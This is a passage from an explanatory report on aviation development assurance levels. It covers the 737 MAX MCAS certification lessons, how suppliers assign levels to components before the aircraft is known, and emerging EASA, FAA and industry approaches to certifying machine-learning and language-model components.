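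Another program on the airplane, the display software, did not work as intended. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. More rigorous checks against the intended design might have caught this error, but the error did not make MCAS push the nose down.

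A higher level for the *function* would have had a better chance of helping. Under ARP4754, a function's level also determines how much work goes into validating its requirements, or checking that they are the right ones. Engineers doing this work might have asked why a function that could move the stabilizer relied on one sensor. But the extra work would have gone to a function they believed had only major failure conditions. Correcting that classification was the more direct remedy, because it would have ruled out the single sensor whatever level the software had.

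### Did Boeing and the FAA follow the rules?

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The reviewers partly agree. They found that Boeing and the FAA followed the rules when they treated the 737 MAX as an amended version of an older airplane and decided which regulations applied to it. Official guidance also supported Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because an earlier form was already flying on a military tanker.

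In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure use this defense to criticize the regulators. They call two crashes of a compliant airplane "clear evidence that the current regulatory system is fundamentally flawed".

Boeing had chosen to meet the objectives of ARP4754A for the 737 MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found numerous instances where its process did not meet them. Boeing applied the method only to the parts of the airplane it was changing. It kept its assumptions about pilots in separate documents, with no obvious way to check whether they still held as the design changed. Reviewers also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a finished design, when they should have shaped it. Boeing relied on pilots before trying to remove the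 hazard, which went against its own instructions for safe design.

The crashes show that the top-down method is vulnerable to a mistaken assumption at the start, and that official guidance can make such an assumption look safe. They are not evidence that the method fails when engineers follow it fully.

The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA initially kept responsibility for approving safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA office overseeing the unit had 45 staff. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were making decisions for the FAA.

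After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also relied on pilots. It had evidence from one successful flight and one fatal one, and it concluded from the successful flight that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure as an interim measure. Its experience after a previous crash should have made it cautious. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA told crews to put on their oxygen masks whenever the cabin altitude warning sounded, but an inspector later watched an American crew hear the warning and leave their masks off.

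### The call to evaluate every change from the top down

In their first recommendation, the reviewers said authorities should evaluate every change to an airplane "from an integrated whole aircraft system perspective", which includes the flight and maintenance crews. A manufacturer would have to assume that a change affects the whole airplane until it had shown otherwise. It would also have to examine the parts that affect the change, such as the sensors that feed a new function.

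Doing a complete new assessment for every small revision would take a lot of work. The reviewers therefore suggested that the depth of the assessment depend on how much the change affects the airplane. But someone has to estimate that effect before doing the assessment, and Boeing estimated that extending MCAS to low speeds did not matter much. The reviewers also recommended that manufacturers give the FAA a list of all changes, however trivial, showing how each one connects to other systems. This would partly solve the problem, because an outsider could then challenge the estimate.

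The NTSB focused on the assumptions about pilots. It recommended that Boeing and other airliner makers reconsider any assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that might accompany the failure. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already found that nobody had a method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design.

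### What has changed since the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States. The new version compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column. The FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

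The FAA also asked for a single safety analysis that covered MCAS and everything connected to it. This broader review found another possible failure, inside a flight control computer, that would have required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that lets each computer shut down false stabilizer commands from the other.

New simulator trials tested four airline crews with false readings and broken angle-of-attack sensors, without telling them what to do. These trials were more realistic than the original ones, but they could not show that pilots almost never fail. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 correct responses in a row. Removing the need for a quick response was therefore a more important improvement than the new trials.

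In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directs the FAA to require safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliners. Manufacturers must consider the effects on the whole airplane and realistic pilot response times, and must update the assessment if they make further significant changes. The act also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

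The FAA's 2024 rule on system safety assessments put the ban on catastrophic single failures into section 25.1309 itself, which had previously required only that catastrophic conditions be extremely improbable. The reviewers had urged the FAA to hurry with these revisions, which drew on an advisory group's 2001 recommendations. The rule alone would not have stopped the original MCAS, because the ban applies only after engineers recognize a condition as catastrophic.

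The circular that accompanies the rule deals more directly with that judgment. It requires manufacturers to consider crews who respond late or not at all, which would probably have exposed the danger of MCAS. But it still lets them assume a correct response under conditions that Boeing believed MCAS met. Whether the new guidance would prevent a similar mistake depends on how realistically manufacturers test whether their systems meet those conditions, and on whether the FAA checks which alerts the pilots saw and heard in the tests.

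## What level does a component have before its aircraft is known?

Boeing misjudged a hazard on an airplane its own engineers were designing, but companies that make displays, navigation receivers or operating systems often start work without knowing which airplane will carry their product or what its pilots will use it for. They can't assess the hazards of an unknown airplane, so they can't work out a level in the usual way.

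Engineers sometimes speak of "a level A display", which can refer to either the required level or the achieved level. The required level is the rigor that a particular use demands. It depends on the component's function, the airplane's failure conditions and the other systems that share the function, so it is undefined until engineers know all three. The achieved level is the rigor with which the developer actually worked, such as whether the programmers met the 62 objectives of level C, and it doesn't change when the display is moved to another airplane.

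### One display in three positions

One type of cockpit display shows pilots the airplane's attitude, meaning how far its nose is up or down and how steeply it is banked. Pilots flying in cloud depend on this information because they cannot see the horizon. Suppose a display unit of this type has a software fault that freezes the picture after a certain sequence of turns, and three airliner manufacturers buy the unit for different positions in the cockpit.

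The FAA's circular on electronic displays in airliners, *AC 25-11B* (2014), gives examples of how severe such failures would be. The levels in the last column follow from the severity classes.

| Position of the unit | Effect of the fault | Class | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby display | The standby display misleads the crew | Major | C |
| One of the two primary displays | One primary display misleads the crew | Hazardous | B |
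| Both primary displays | Both primary displays mislead the crew | Catastrophic | A |

The fault is identical in all three airplanes, and so is the work that the supplier did to find it.

The required level also depends on the aircraft's other equipment. The FAA classes misleading attitude information on one primary display as catastrophic if the standby display has also failed, because the crew may not be able to tell which display is correct. If the standby display is level C, the rules for combining independent components therefore require level A for the primary display, even though a fault in that display alone is classed only as hazardous.

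The FAA's example hazard classes for engine displays depend on the design of the engine controls. It classes the loss of essential readings for more than one engine as hazardous, assuming that automatic controls keep the engines within safe limits. If the pilots had to keep the engines within those limits by watching the readings, the same loss would be catastrophic. The FAA gives no class for displays that pilots also use as controls, such as touchscreens, noting that the class depends on the system being controlled.

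### One failure in different airplanes

SAE classes the loss of all wheel braking as hazardous on its imaginary S18 airliner. In *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), its circular for small airplanes, the FAA suggests classing the same failure as major for airplanes heavier than 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg) and minor for lighter ones. A brake computer that needed level B in the airliner might need only level D in a light airplane.

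In this example the severity changes with the airplane, but the required level can differ even when the severity is the same. The FAA divides small airplanes into four certification classes and gives each its own levels and probability limits, as this excerpt from its table shows. The first letter in each cell is the level for the primary system that performs a function, and the second is the level for a secondary system that backs it up. The number is the permitted frequency per flight hour.

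| Airplane class | Typical airplanes | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | C, D (10⁻⁴) | C, D (10⁻⁵) | C, C (10⁻⁶) |
| II | Several piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 pounds | C, D (10⁻⁵) | C, C (10⁻⁶) | C, C (10⁻⁷) |
| III | Piston or turbine power, over 6,000 pounds | C, D (10⁻⁵) | C, C (10⁻⁷) | B, C (10⁻⁸) |
| IV | Commuter airplanes | C, D (10⁻⁵) | B, C (10⁻⁷) | A, B (10⁻⁹) |

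According to the FAA's examples, misleading attitude information is catastrophic in a light airplane too. Yet the primary attitude display needs only level C in Class I, compared with level A in Class IV. A display developed to level C could therefore be the primary attitude display in a light airplane, but at most a standby display in an airliner.

The FAA derived the limit for Class I much as British regulators had derived theirs for Concorde. Single-engine airplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Airplane systems caused about a tenth of these, and the FAA assumed that a light airplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions:

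10⁻⁴ × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

This is a thousand times the limit for airliners, because the starting accident rate is a hundred times higher and the FAA divides the allowance among a tenth as many failure conditions.

The agency accepted lower levels to make new electronics affordable for small airplanes. Most accidents in these airplanes result from pilots' decisions, often because pilots lose track of terrain or weather, which modern displays help them follow. The FAA reports that a demonstration program in Alaska reduced accident rates by installing new electronics in small airplanes, and that such installations would have been too expensive without the four classes. The required level thus reflects a policy judgment about costs and benefits as well as the harm a failure could do. An FAA manager was still teaching the reduced levels to equipment makers in a 2023 presentation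 (Ocker's *Software and AEH Updates*).

Some airplanes have features of more than one class. The FAA describes one that handles like a Class II airplane but flies as fast, high and far as a Class III airplane. The two classes require different levels only for primary systems with catastrophic failure conditions, which need level C in Class II and level B in Class III. The FAA considers it reasonable to choose the higher level for such an airplane. A supplier that knew the display's function and had a drawing of the airplane might still have to wait for this decision to learn the display's level.

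### Choosing a level in advance

When the aircraft is not yet known, suppliers assume a level. They estimate how severe a failure would be in the kind of aircraft and use they expect, then develop the component to the corresponding level. They record the assumptions behind that choice so that whoever installs the component can check them.

The FAA and EASA publish technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for common types of equipment, such as displays and receivers. The agencies can approve a unit under these orders before anyone installs it. As Ocker explains, the supplier must normally develop the unit's software to at least the level that matches the failure class in the standard. A supplier can justify a lower level for a particular intended installation, but must document this in the installation manual and may have to restrict where customers can use the unit.

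EASA's rules separate the failure class a supplier assumes from the level to which it developed its software. Under *Subpart A* (2018), the general part of EASA's equipment standards, suppliers had to declare the level to which they had developed and verified their software. If they lacked data about the aircraft, they could assume a failure class, as long as they met the minimum level in the standard. EASA warned that the class could change with the design of a particular aircraft. In *CS-ETSO Amendment 18* (2025), EASA revised these rules and also asks suppliers without such data to declare the class they assumed.

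Operating systems are harder to assign a level to because they don't perform an aircraft function of their own. The same operating system could run a weather display or the flight controls. A Honeywell certification manager told Aviation Today (*Reusable Software Components*, 2005) that there was "no way to get a TSO" for an operating system, because technical standard orders (TSOs) are tied to functions.

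The FAA offered another approach in *Reusable Software Components* (2004). For each DO-178B objective, the developer of an operating system states whether it has met the objective fully, partly or not at all, what it assumed, and what work remains. For example, it might assume that the customer will use the same compiler with the same settings. A customer that changes the compiler cannot take credit for the objectives that depended on this assumption.

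The FAA warns that a reusable component is unlikely to meet every objective by itself. Its developer can't check the component's requirements against those of a system that nobody has designed yet, or measure its timing alongside programs that other companies haven't written. An operating system advertised as level A therefore means that its developer has done its share of the level A work. The FAA accepts the component only after approving a first product that uses it, and stresses in the acceptance letter that this does not approve the component for any other project.

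Car suppliers follow a similar procedure under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It grades rigor with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D, but unlike in aviation, D is the most demanding, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. A component developed without a particular vehicle in mind is called a safety element out of context. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier assumes an ASIL and conditions of use, which can include safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier then tests the component under those assumptions and writes a safety manual with instructions for the carmaker on installing and checking it. The main difference from aviation is that the automotive standard names this practice and gives it a dedicated chapter. *Demystifying ASIL/SIL Certification*,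 by the chip maker Analog Devices, describes a misunderstanding also found in aviation, the widespread belief that these ratings belong to components and carry over to new uses without reassessment.

### Comparing the required and achieved levels

After choosing a component, an airplane manufacturer can do the hazard assessment and find the required level. It then compares the required level with the level the supplier achieved. The FAA asks for this check in small airplanes even if the equipment already has its own approval.

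Even if the two levels match, the manufacturer still has to check the supplier's assumptions. Suppose the supplier developed a standby display to level C and assumed that the primary displays would be level A. If the manufacturer installs it with level B primary displays, the standby display still matches the assumed level, but the combination does not satisfy the rules.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) also tells manufacturers to examine how existing software has performed in earlier installations. They must plan how to resolve any past problems that could affect safety in the new airplane, whatever the software's level.

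A manufacturer can use a component if its achieved level is higher than the required one. The FAA applies this principle to old software too. Under DO-178A, which predates the five lettered levels, software had levels 1 to 3. The FAA accepts level 2 software where the new airplane requires level B, C or D, but not where it requires level A. However, a higher level than required does not make up for parts that fail too often.

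If the achieved level is too low, the manufacturer has a few options.

#### Doing the missing work

The supplier can bring the software up to the required level. The FAA expects the supplier to upgrade the processes and procedures too, including those for the tools used to develop or test the software.

How hard it is to raise a component's level depends on the level it starts from. Going from level C to level A is expensive, but the supplier already has the requirements and design documents. A supplier starting from level D may never have written the detailed requirements needed for level C. If engineers write them afterwards by reading the code, they may copy its mistakes into the requirements, and the program will then pass its tests despite those mistakes.

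The *Standard Specification for Verification of Aircraft Systems and Equipment*, from the standards body ASTM, describes a process for verifying a complete system whose software has not been through the usual development assurance. This could help when a supplier cannot reconstruct its records. It probably suits simple equipment best, since testers can't cover all the states of a complex system.

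#### Protecting the airplane from the component

The manufacturer can instead change the design so that a fault in the component cannot cause the failure condition by itself. For example, it could add an independent monitor that compares the attitude on the displays with readings from other sensors and blanks the displays if they are wrong. The FAA classes misleading attitude on both primary displays as catastrophic, but the loss of all primary attitude displays as major or hazardous, because the crew can turn to the standby display.

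A level A monitor could make a level C display acceptable, but not a level D one, because every component in a combination whose failure would be catastrophic must be at least level C. The manufacturer also has to develop the monitor, which may cost more than buying a higher-level display.

#### Refusing the component for that use

The manufacturer can also reject the component, or accept it only for a less demanding function. The FAA treats failures of weather displays in light airplanes as minor, on the understanding that pilots use them for planning and not to maneuver around storms. A display rejected for showing attitude might therefore still be acceptable for showing weather.

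Such a restriction only works if pilots respect it. A pilot who can see a gap between two storms on the screen may be tempted to fly through it, even if the manual forbids using the display that way. The manufacturer would be relying on an assumption about how pilots behave, as Boeing did with MCAS.

### Why some suppliers build to level A

A supplier that does not know its customers can develop everything to level A. Level A is the highest, so its components will have been developed rigorously enough for any airplane. LynuxWorks, for example, marketed its LynxOS-178 operating system as meeting the level A objectives of DO-178B.

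Developing a program to level A before a customer asks for it can make commercial sense because upgrading later is costly. Suppose, hypothetically, that level A would add $2 million to the cost of development now, while upgrading after a customer asked would cost $5 million. Developing to level A now is then cheaper if the chance that a customer will need it is greater than 40 percent. It also spares that customer the wait for an upgrade. The chance is more likely to be that high for an operating system that many companies might put in many kinds of equipment than for a display for light airplanes.

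The extra cost recurs with each later change, which also needs level A work. The FAA's acceptance of a reusable component no longer applies once the supplier changes it, so the supplier has to assess the effects of the change and have the new version accepted as part of another project. This may discourage the supplier from making small improvements.

Customers who need only level C or D pay for rigor that their own hazard assessment does not require. If the price stops them from buying safety equipment, the higher level could lead to deaths. The FAA introduced the reduced levels for small airplanes in 1999 to make it easier to install "safety enhancing new technologies". It worried that high certification costs would exclude much of the fleet.

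To see how large this effect could be, suppose light airplanes have 100 fatal accidents per million flight hours, the historical rate on which the FAA based its limit for Class I. Suppose also that a new display would prevent a fifth of these accidents if every owner bought it.

- **Level C display:** Every owner can afford it, so it prevents 20 accidents. Suppose its own faults cause one accident, which is as many as the Class I limit of 10⁻⁶ allows for a catastrophic condition. The total falls to 81.
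- **Level A display:** Only three owners in ten can afford it, so it prevents 6 accidents. Even if it never causes one, the total is 94.

The result depends on how much the price rises and how many owners the increase deters, and both are guesses here. If level A added little to the price, it would be the better choice. But a supplier or regulator can't assume that the most rigorous option is the safest without considering who will go without the equipment.

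### A level A component in the wrong job

Building a component to level A makes its development rigorous enough for any aircraft, but it can't cover functions that the supplier never considered. Suppose a supplier develops a moving-map display to level A. The display is required to show a new picture once a second, which is ample for a map because an airplane flying at 140 knots moves only 72 meters in that time. The programmers meet the requirement, and the testers confirm this with the independence and coverage required for level A.

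A manufacturer then decides to show the airplane's attitude on the same unit. If the airplane rolls at 15 degrees per second, the horizon on the screen can lag by up to 15 degrees. A pilot in cloud who used it to level the wings could easily overcorrect. The software meets its requirements, so checking it against them again would not reveal the problem.

A separate rule, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, requires equipment in large airplanes to be of a kind and design "appropriate to its intended function" and requires manufacturers to install it within its specified limitations. The supplier's level A records can help the manufacturer see what the map display was designed to do, but they contain no requirements or tests for showing attitude. Until engineers write those requirements and develop the software to meet them, the unit has no achieved level for that function.

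## How does aviation assign levels to machine-learning components?

Engineers determine the required level of a machine-learning component as they would for any other item, by working down from the failure conditions of the function it serves. Showing that the component has achieved that level is harder, because this depends on work such as writing detailed requirements and tracing code to them. Much of that work makes little sense for a program that learned its behavior from examples.

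A typical component of this kind is a neural network, made up of many simple units (neurons) that multiply their inputs by stored numbers (weights) and add up the results. To train a network to find runways, developers give it thousands of images in which people have marked the runway, and a computer adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the marks.

### Why trained models do not fit the item standards

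*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data determine what a trained model does, much as instructions determine what ordinary software does. The white paper came from a group that included engineers from Airbus and Thales.

The ground spoiler rule from the discussion of test coverage shows why this matters. A single neuron can perform the part of the rule that reads "weight on the wheels or wheels spinning". It adds the two signals, each 1 or 0, and subtracts 0.5, so the result is positive if either is present. If training had produced 1.5 instead of 0.5, the result would be positive only if both were present. That is the same mistake as typing "and" instead of "or", but the code is identical in both versions, and one test runs all of it.

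The same thing happens in whole networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins Aerospace, note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage. Testers could easily try every combination of inputs for a neuron with two inputs, but not for a network that reads images.

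Developers also cannot trace a model's individual weights to requirements. DO-178C calls for low-level requirements at level C and above, but nobody can write one for a single weight among a million, because no single weight has a meaning that a person could state.

Mistakes can also arise in places that the software standard does not cover. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three: the type of model may be too simple for the task, the training data may be unrepresentative of what the model will encounter, or the training procedure may not find the best available weights. After training, engineers can also introduce errors when they move the network from a powerful computer to a small one on the aircraft, because its answers may change slightly.

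### The level still comes from the aircraft

None of this affects how severe a failure would be, so regulators and industry have kept the top-down assignment. SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), stresses that developers must still do a functional hazard assessment and that the safety effect determines which objectives they must meet.

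The draft standard adds one layer, the machine learning constituent, to the breakdown from aircraft to system to item. A constituent is one or more models and the data processing they need, which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. It gets its requirements and assurance level from the system above it. Developers follow the draft standard to design and train the model, then use DO-178C and DO-254 for the software and electronics that run it.

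Developers cannot assign a component a lower level because it uses machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let them lower a model's level simply because it is a small part of a larger system. It is less clear whether EASA would accept a neural network as the level C item in the usual division of a catastrophic condition between independent level A and level C items.

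EASA has proposed one departure from the usual assignment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarizes the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, describes a credit for "net safety benefit". If a developer demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the system's required level by one. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, the level could not fall below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case.

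The reasoning resembles the FAA's case for lower levels in light airplanes, but the FAA could draw on accident records. The benefit of a new AI system would often have to be forecast. If the developer overestimated it, the system would get too much credit and also be developed less carefully. EASA's proposal to let systems run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data could help.

### EASA's approach

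EASA issued general guidance before approving any applications. It published a roadmap in 2020 and revised it in 2023. It has also published a series of non-binding concept papers on the evidence it expects from developers. The second, from March 2024, covers AI that assists or works with people. The third, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds more kinds of AI and systems with greater autonomy.

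The concept papers sort AI by the role left to humans. EASA (2026) summarized the scheme for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September:

| AI level | Role of the AI | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information in the background | Does not interact with the AI |
| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Makes the decisions |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically | Oversees the AI |
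| 3 | Operates with full or nearly full authority | Intervenes rarely or never |

These numbers measure something different from development assurance levels, though the two are easy to confuse. A system that shows pilots the airplane's attitude leaves every decision to them, so an AI version would be at AI level 1. But showing misleading attitude information on both primary displays would be catastrophic, so the function would need development assurance level A.

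#### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance in place of the work that no longer fits. It extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the model performs as required, tolerates small disturbances and works on new data. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA considered the last of these requirements the main challenge.

The work proceeds roughly as follows:

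1. Developers write requirements for the constituent, including how accurate it must be.
2. They collect and label data, check its quality, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the model and record how they produced each version, so that an auditor can trace it back to the raw data.
4. They test the model on independent data and estimate how much worse it might perform in service.
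5. They freeze it, install it on the aircraft's computer and check that its performance has not changed.

Engineers draw this as a W because it adds a second V-shaped sequence of design and checking beside the usual one. EASA also wants the model's outputs explained well enough for pilots to use them and for engineers to investigate errors, and it wants data recorded for accident investigators.

#### The operational design domain

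To judge whether their data are representative, developers first define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component may be used. For a camera system, these might include the time of day, visibility and types of runway. According to the blog post, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least establish that the model produced it in conditions for which developers trained and tested the model.

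The argument therefore depends heavily on the ODD, and developers have had little help in writing one. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center developed their own method because EASA had not provided further guidance, as they explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A condition left out of the ODD has much the same effect as a function missing from the hazard assessment, because nobody will collect data for that condition and the tests won't reveal the gap.

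#### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. The proposal is partly a response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its provisions for high-risk AI. It covers AI levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the model looks for patterns in unlabeled data. EASA postponed rules on generative AI and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

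The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA would initially accept only components below level B that were trained by supervised learning before installation.

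### The FAA's approach

The FAA started with individual projects and expects general rules to follow. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles but no detailed requirements. Three of the principles in Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary bear directly on levels. The FAA wants to use existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and to begin with less critical functions, such as advisory functions at level D. It also wants to distinguish "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service, and it will consider learned AI first.

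An applicant with a new kind of component can agree with the FAA on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, did this for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so a bad one would have little effect on safety.

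Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the origin of the training data, the training procedure and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that accepts such evidence for several types of equipment. The project showed that a neural network can fit into the existing process. However, Collins did not have to supply low-level requirements or code coverage at level D, so the project avoided two of the main difficulties.

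### The joint standard and what it permits

The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, so developers cannot use it for a component whose hazard assessment leads to a higher level. It will also cover only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

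The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the finished model. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

The usual defense of judging ordinary software by its development process is that its failure rate is too low to measure. But developers of a neural network have to measure its error rate anyway, and the rates required at level C may be high enough to verify by testing. The FAA's demand therefore seems reasonable for the levels that the draft covers, though it would not by itself solve the problem of measuring failure rates at level A.

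The committee has had trouble finishing the document. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the date as the third quarter. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Development assurance levels | Kinds of learning |
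|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published March 2024; not binding | Initially C and below | Mainly supervised, before service |
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Comments closed August 12, 2026; not binding | Limits for some techniques | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge |
| EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed March 2026; not adopted | Effort depends on risk | Supervised and unsupervised |
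| FAA roadmap | Published 2024; no detailed rules | Case by case, starting with uses such as D | Models that no longer change |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | C and D | Supervised, before service |

### Finding a runway with a camera

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a neural network to find the runway in images from a camera in the airplane's nose. The network marks the runway's four corners, and ordinary software uses them to calculate whether the airplane is on the correct approach path. The classes and numbers in this example are illustrative.

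| Use | Failure condition | Likely class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the runway on a display in clear daylight | The outline is wrong, but the pilots can see the runway | Minor | D |
| Warning pilots who stray from the approach path | The system wrongly confirms that they are on the path | Major | C |
| Guiding an automatic landing in fog, with no other guidance | The airplane follows a false path into the ground | Catastrophic | A |

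The same network could serve all three uses, but the draft standard would apply only to the first two. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a 2026 paper on certifying neural networks, reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C for a few applications, including the related task of recognizing runway signs. It adds that higher levels need dedicated methods.

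For the warning system at level C, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour allows a misleading result in one of every 50,000 approaches, if each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach. To be 95 percent confident of meeting that limit, engineers would need about 150,000 test approaches without a misleading result, if they treat the network's errors like the failures of a part and rely on the network alone.

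They could reduce this number by adding a conventional program that checks whether the corners fit the known size of the runway and move smoothly from one image to the next. If this check catches 99 of every 100 misleading approaches, the network itself may be wrong in one approach in 500:

1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000.

About 1,500 approaches without an error would then be enough for the network. But the engineers also have to show that the check is as good as they assumed, which requires it to catch about 300 network errors without missing any. At one error in 500 approaches, that many errors would take about 150,000 approaches to occur naturally. In practice, the engineers would feed false corners into the check and then have to argue that these resemble the network's real errors.

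#### What the data must contain

The engineers next define the operational design domain. It might include paved runways with standard markings, daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometers and no snow. The data have to cover these conditions in combination. The test data should come from runways that were not in the training set, because the network might otherwise do well by memorizing familiar airports. The engineers also need images from just outside the domain to test whether the system detects when it should not give an answer.

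They have to count approaches instead of images, because consecutive images show the same runway in the same light, and an error in one is likely to recur in the next. At ten images a second, the last minute of an approach yields 600 images, so 1,500 approaches yield 900,000. A network that is right in 99 percent of those images might make six brief errors in each approach, which the check could filter out, or it might be wrong throughout one approach in a hundred, which is five times the limit.

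An average can also hide a dangerous combination of conditions. Four kinds of light, four kinds of weather, three runway surfaces and three approach angles make 144 combinations, which leaves about ten test approaches for each. Ten successes with a low sun over a wet runway would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate there is below 26 percent. An airline whose flights often arrive in those conditions could have a much worse record than the overall result suggests. The engineers would need to test suspect combinations more heavily or exclude them from the domain.

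For the automatic landing, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would allow one error in 500 million approaches. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take about 1.5 billion approaches.

### Language models on aircraft

Aircraft companies have started exploring large language models, mostly for work whose output a person can check. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and the first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, 2026). The agenda for EASA's AI conference in Cologne (EASA, 2025) included a Lufthansa project on a language-model assistant for troubleshooting.

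Many of these uses are on the ground, where a development assurance level may not apply. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organization may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the developer should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. For example, a tool that suggests repairs may need no qualification if mechanics look up each repair in the approved manual, but the developer should qualify it if they skip the manual when they are in a hurry.

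No routine approval path exists for a language model that performs an aircraft function. EASA's proposed rules leave generative AI for later. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 would probably exclude most current language models, because developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. The committee plans a report on reinforcement learning, but not yet a standard, for mid-2027.

The proposed third concept paper has the broadest scope. According to the blog post, it includes large language models and allows off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. It still covers only AI for specific jobs in defined contexts, and EASA regards artificial general intelligence as outside what it can currently certify. A language model might therefore qualify for a particular task, such as finding the right checklist, but not as a general-purpose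 model.

In principle, an applicant could already propose such a task to the FAA through an issue paper, or to EASA through special conditions. But the applicant would probably struggle to supply the kind of evidence that Collins did. Collins could describe how it had collected its training data and the conditions in which its network would operate. An avionics company that buys a language model may not know what text the developer trained it on, and would find it hard to state the limits of what a pilot might ask.

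Keeping the model in an advisory role would lower the required level only if pilots would notice bad advice. EASA warns that people may trust AI too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Pilots can easily reject a wrong altitude recommendation, but they may find it harder to reject a wrong answer about an unfamiliar engine problem if it is fluent and plausible. The hazard assessment would have to consider what happens if the crew believes that answer.

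## What happens when the procedure is applied to a general-purpose model?

A language model that only finds checklists for pilots has a specific function, so engineers can assign it a development assurance level. Most language models are general-purpose and have no such fixed function. They can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into products that their developers did not have in mind when training them. A developer still has to decide whether its model is safe to release, and could try to use the aviation procedure to do so.

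### The steps for a model without a product

Suppose a developer has trained a general-purpose model, has no customers yet, and asks a safety engineer to assign the model a development assurance level.

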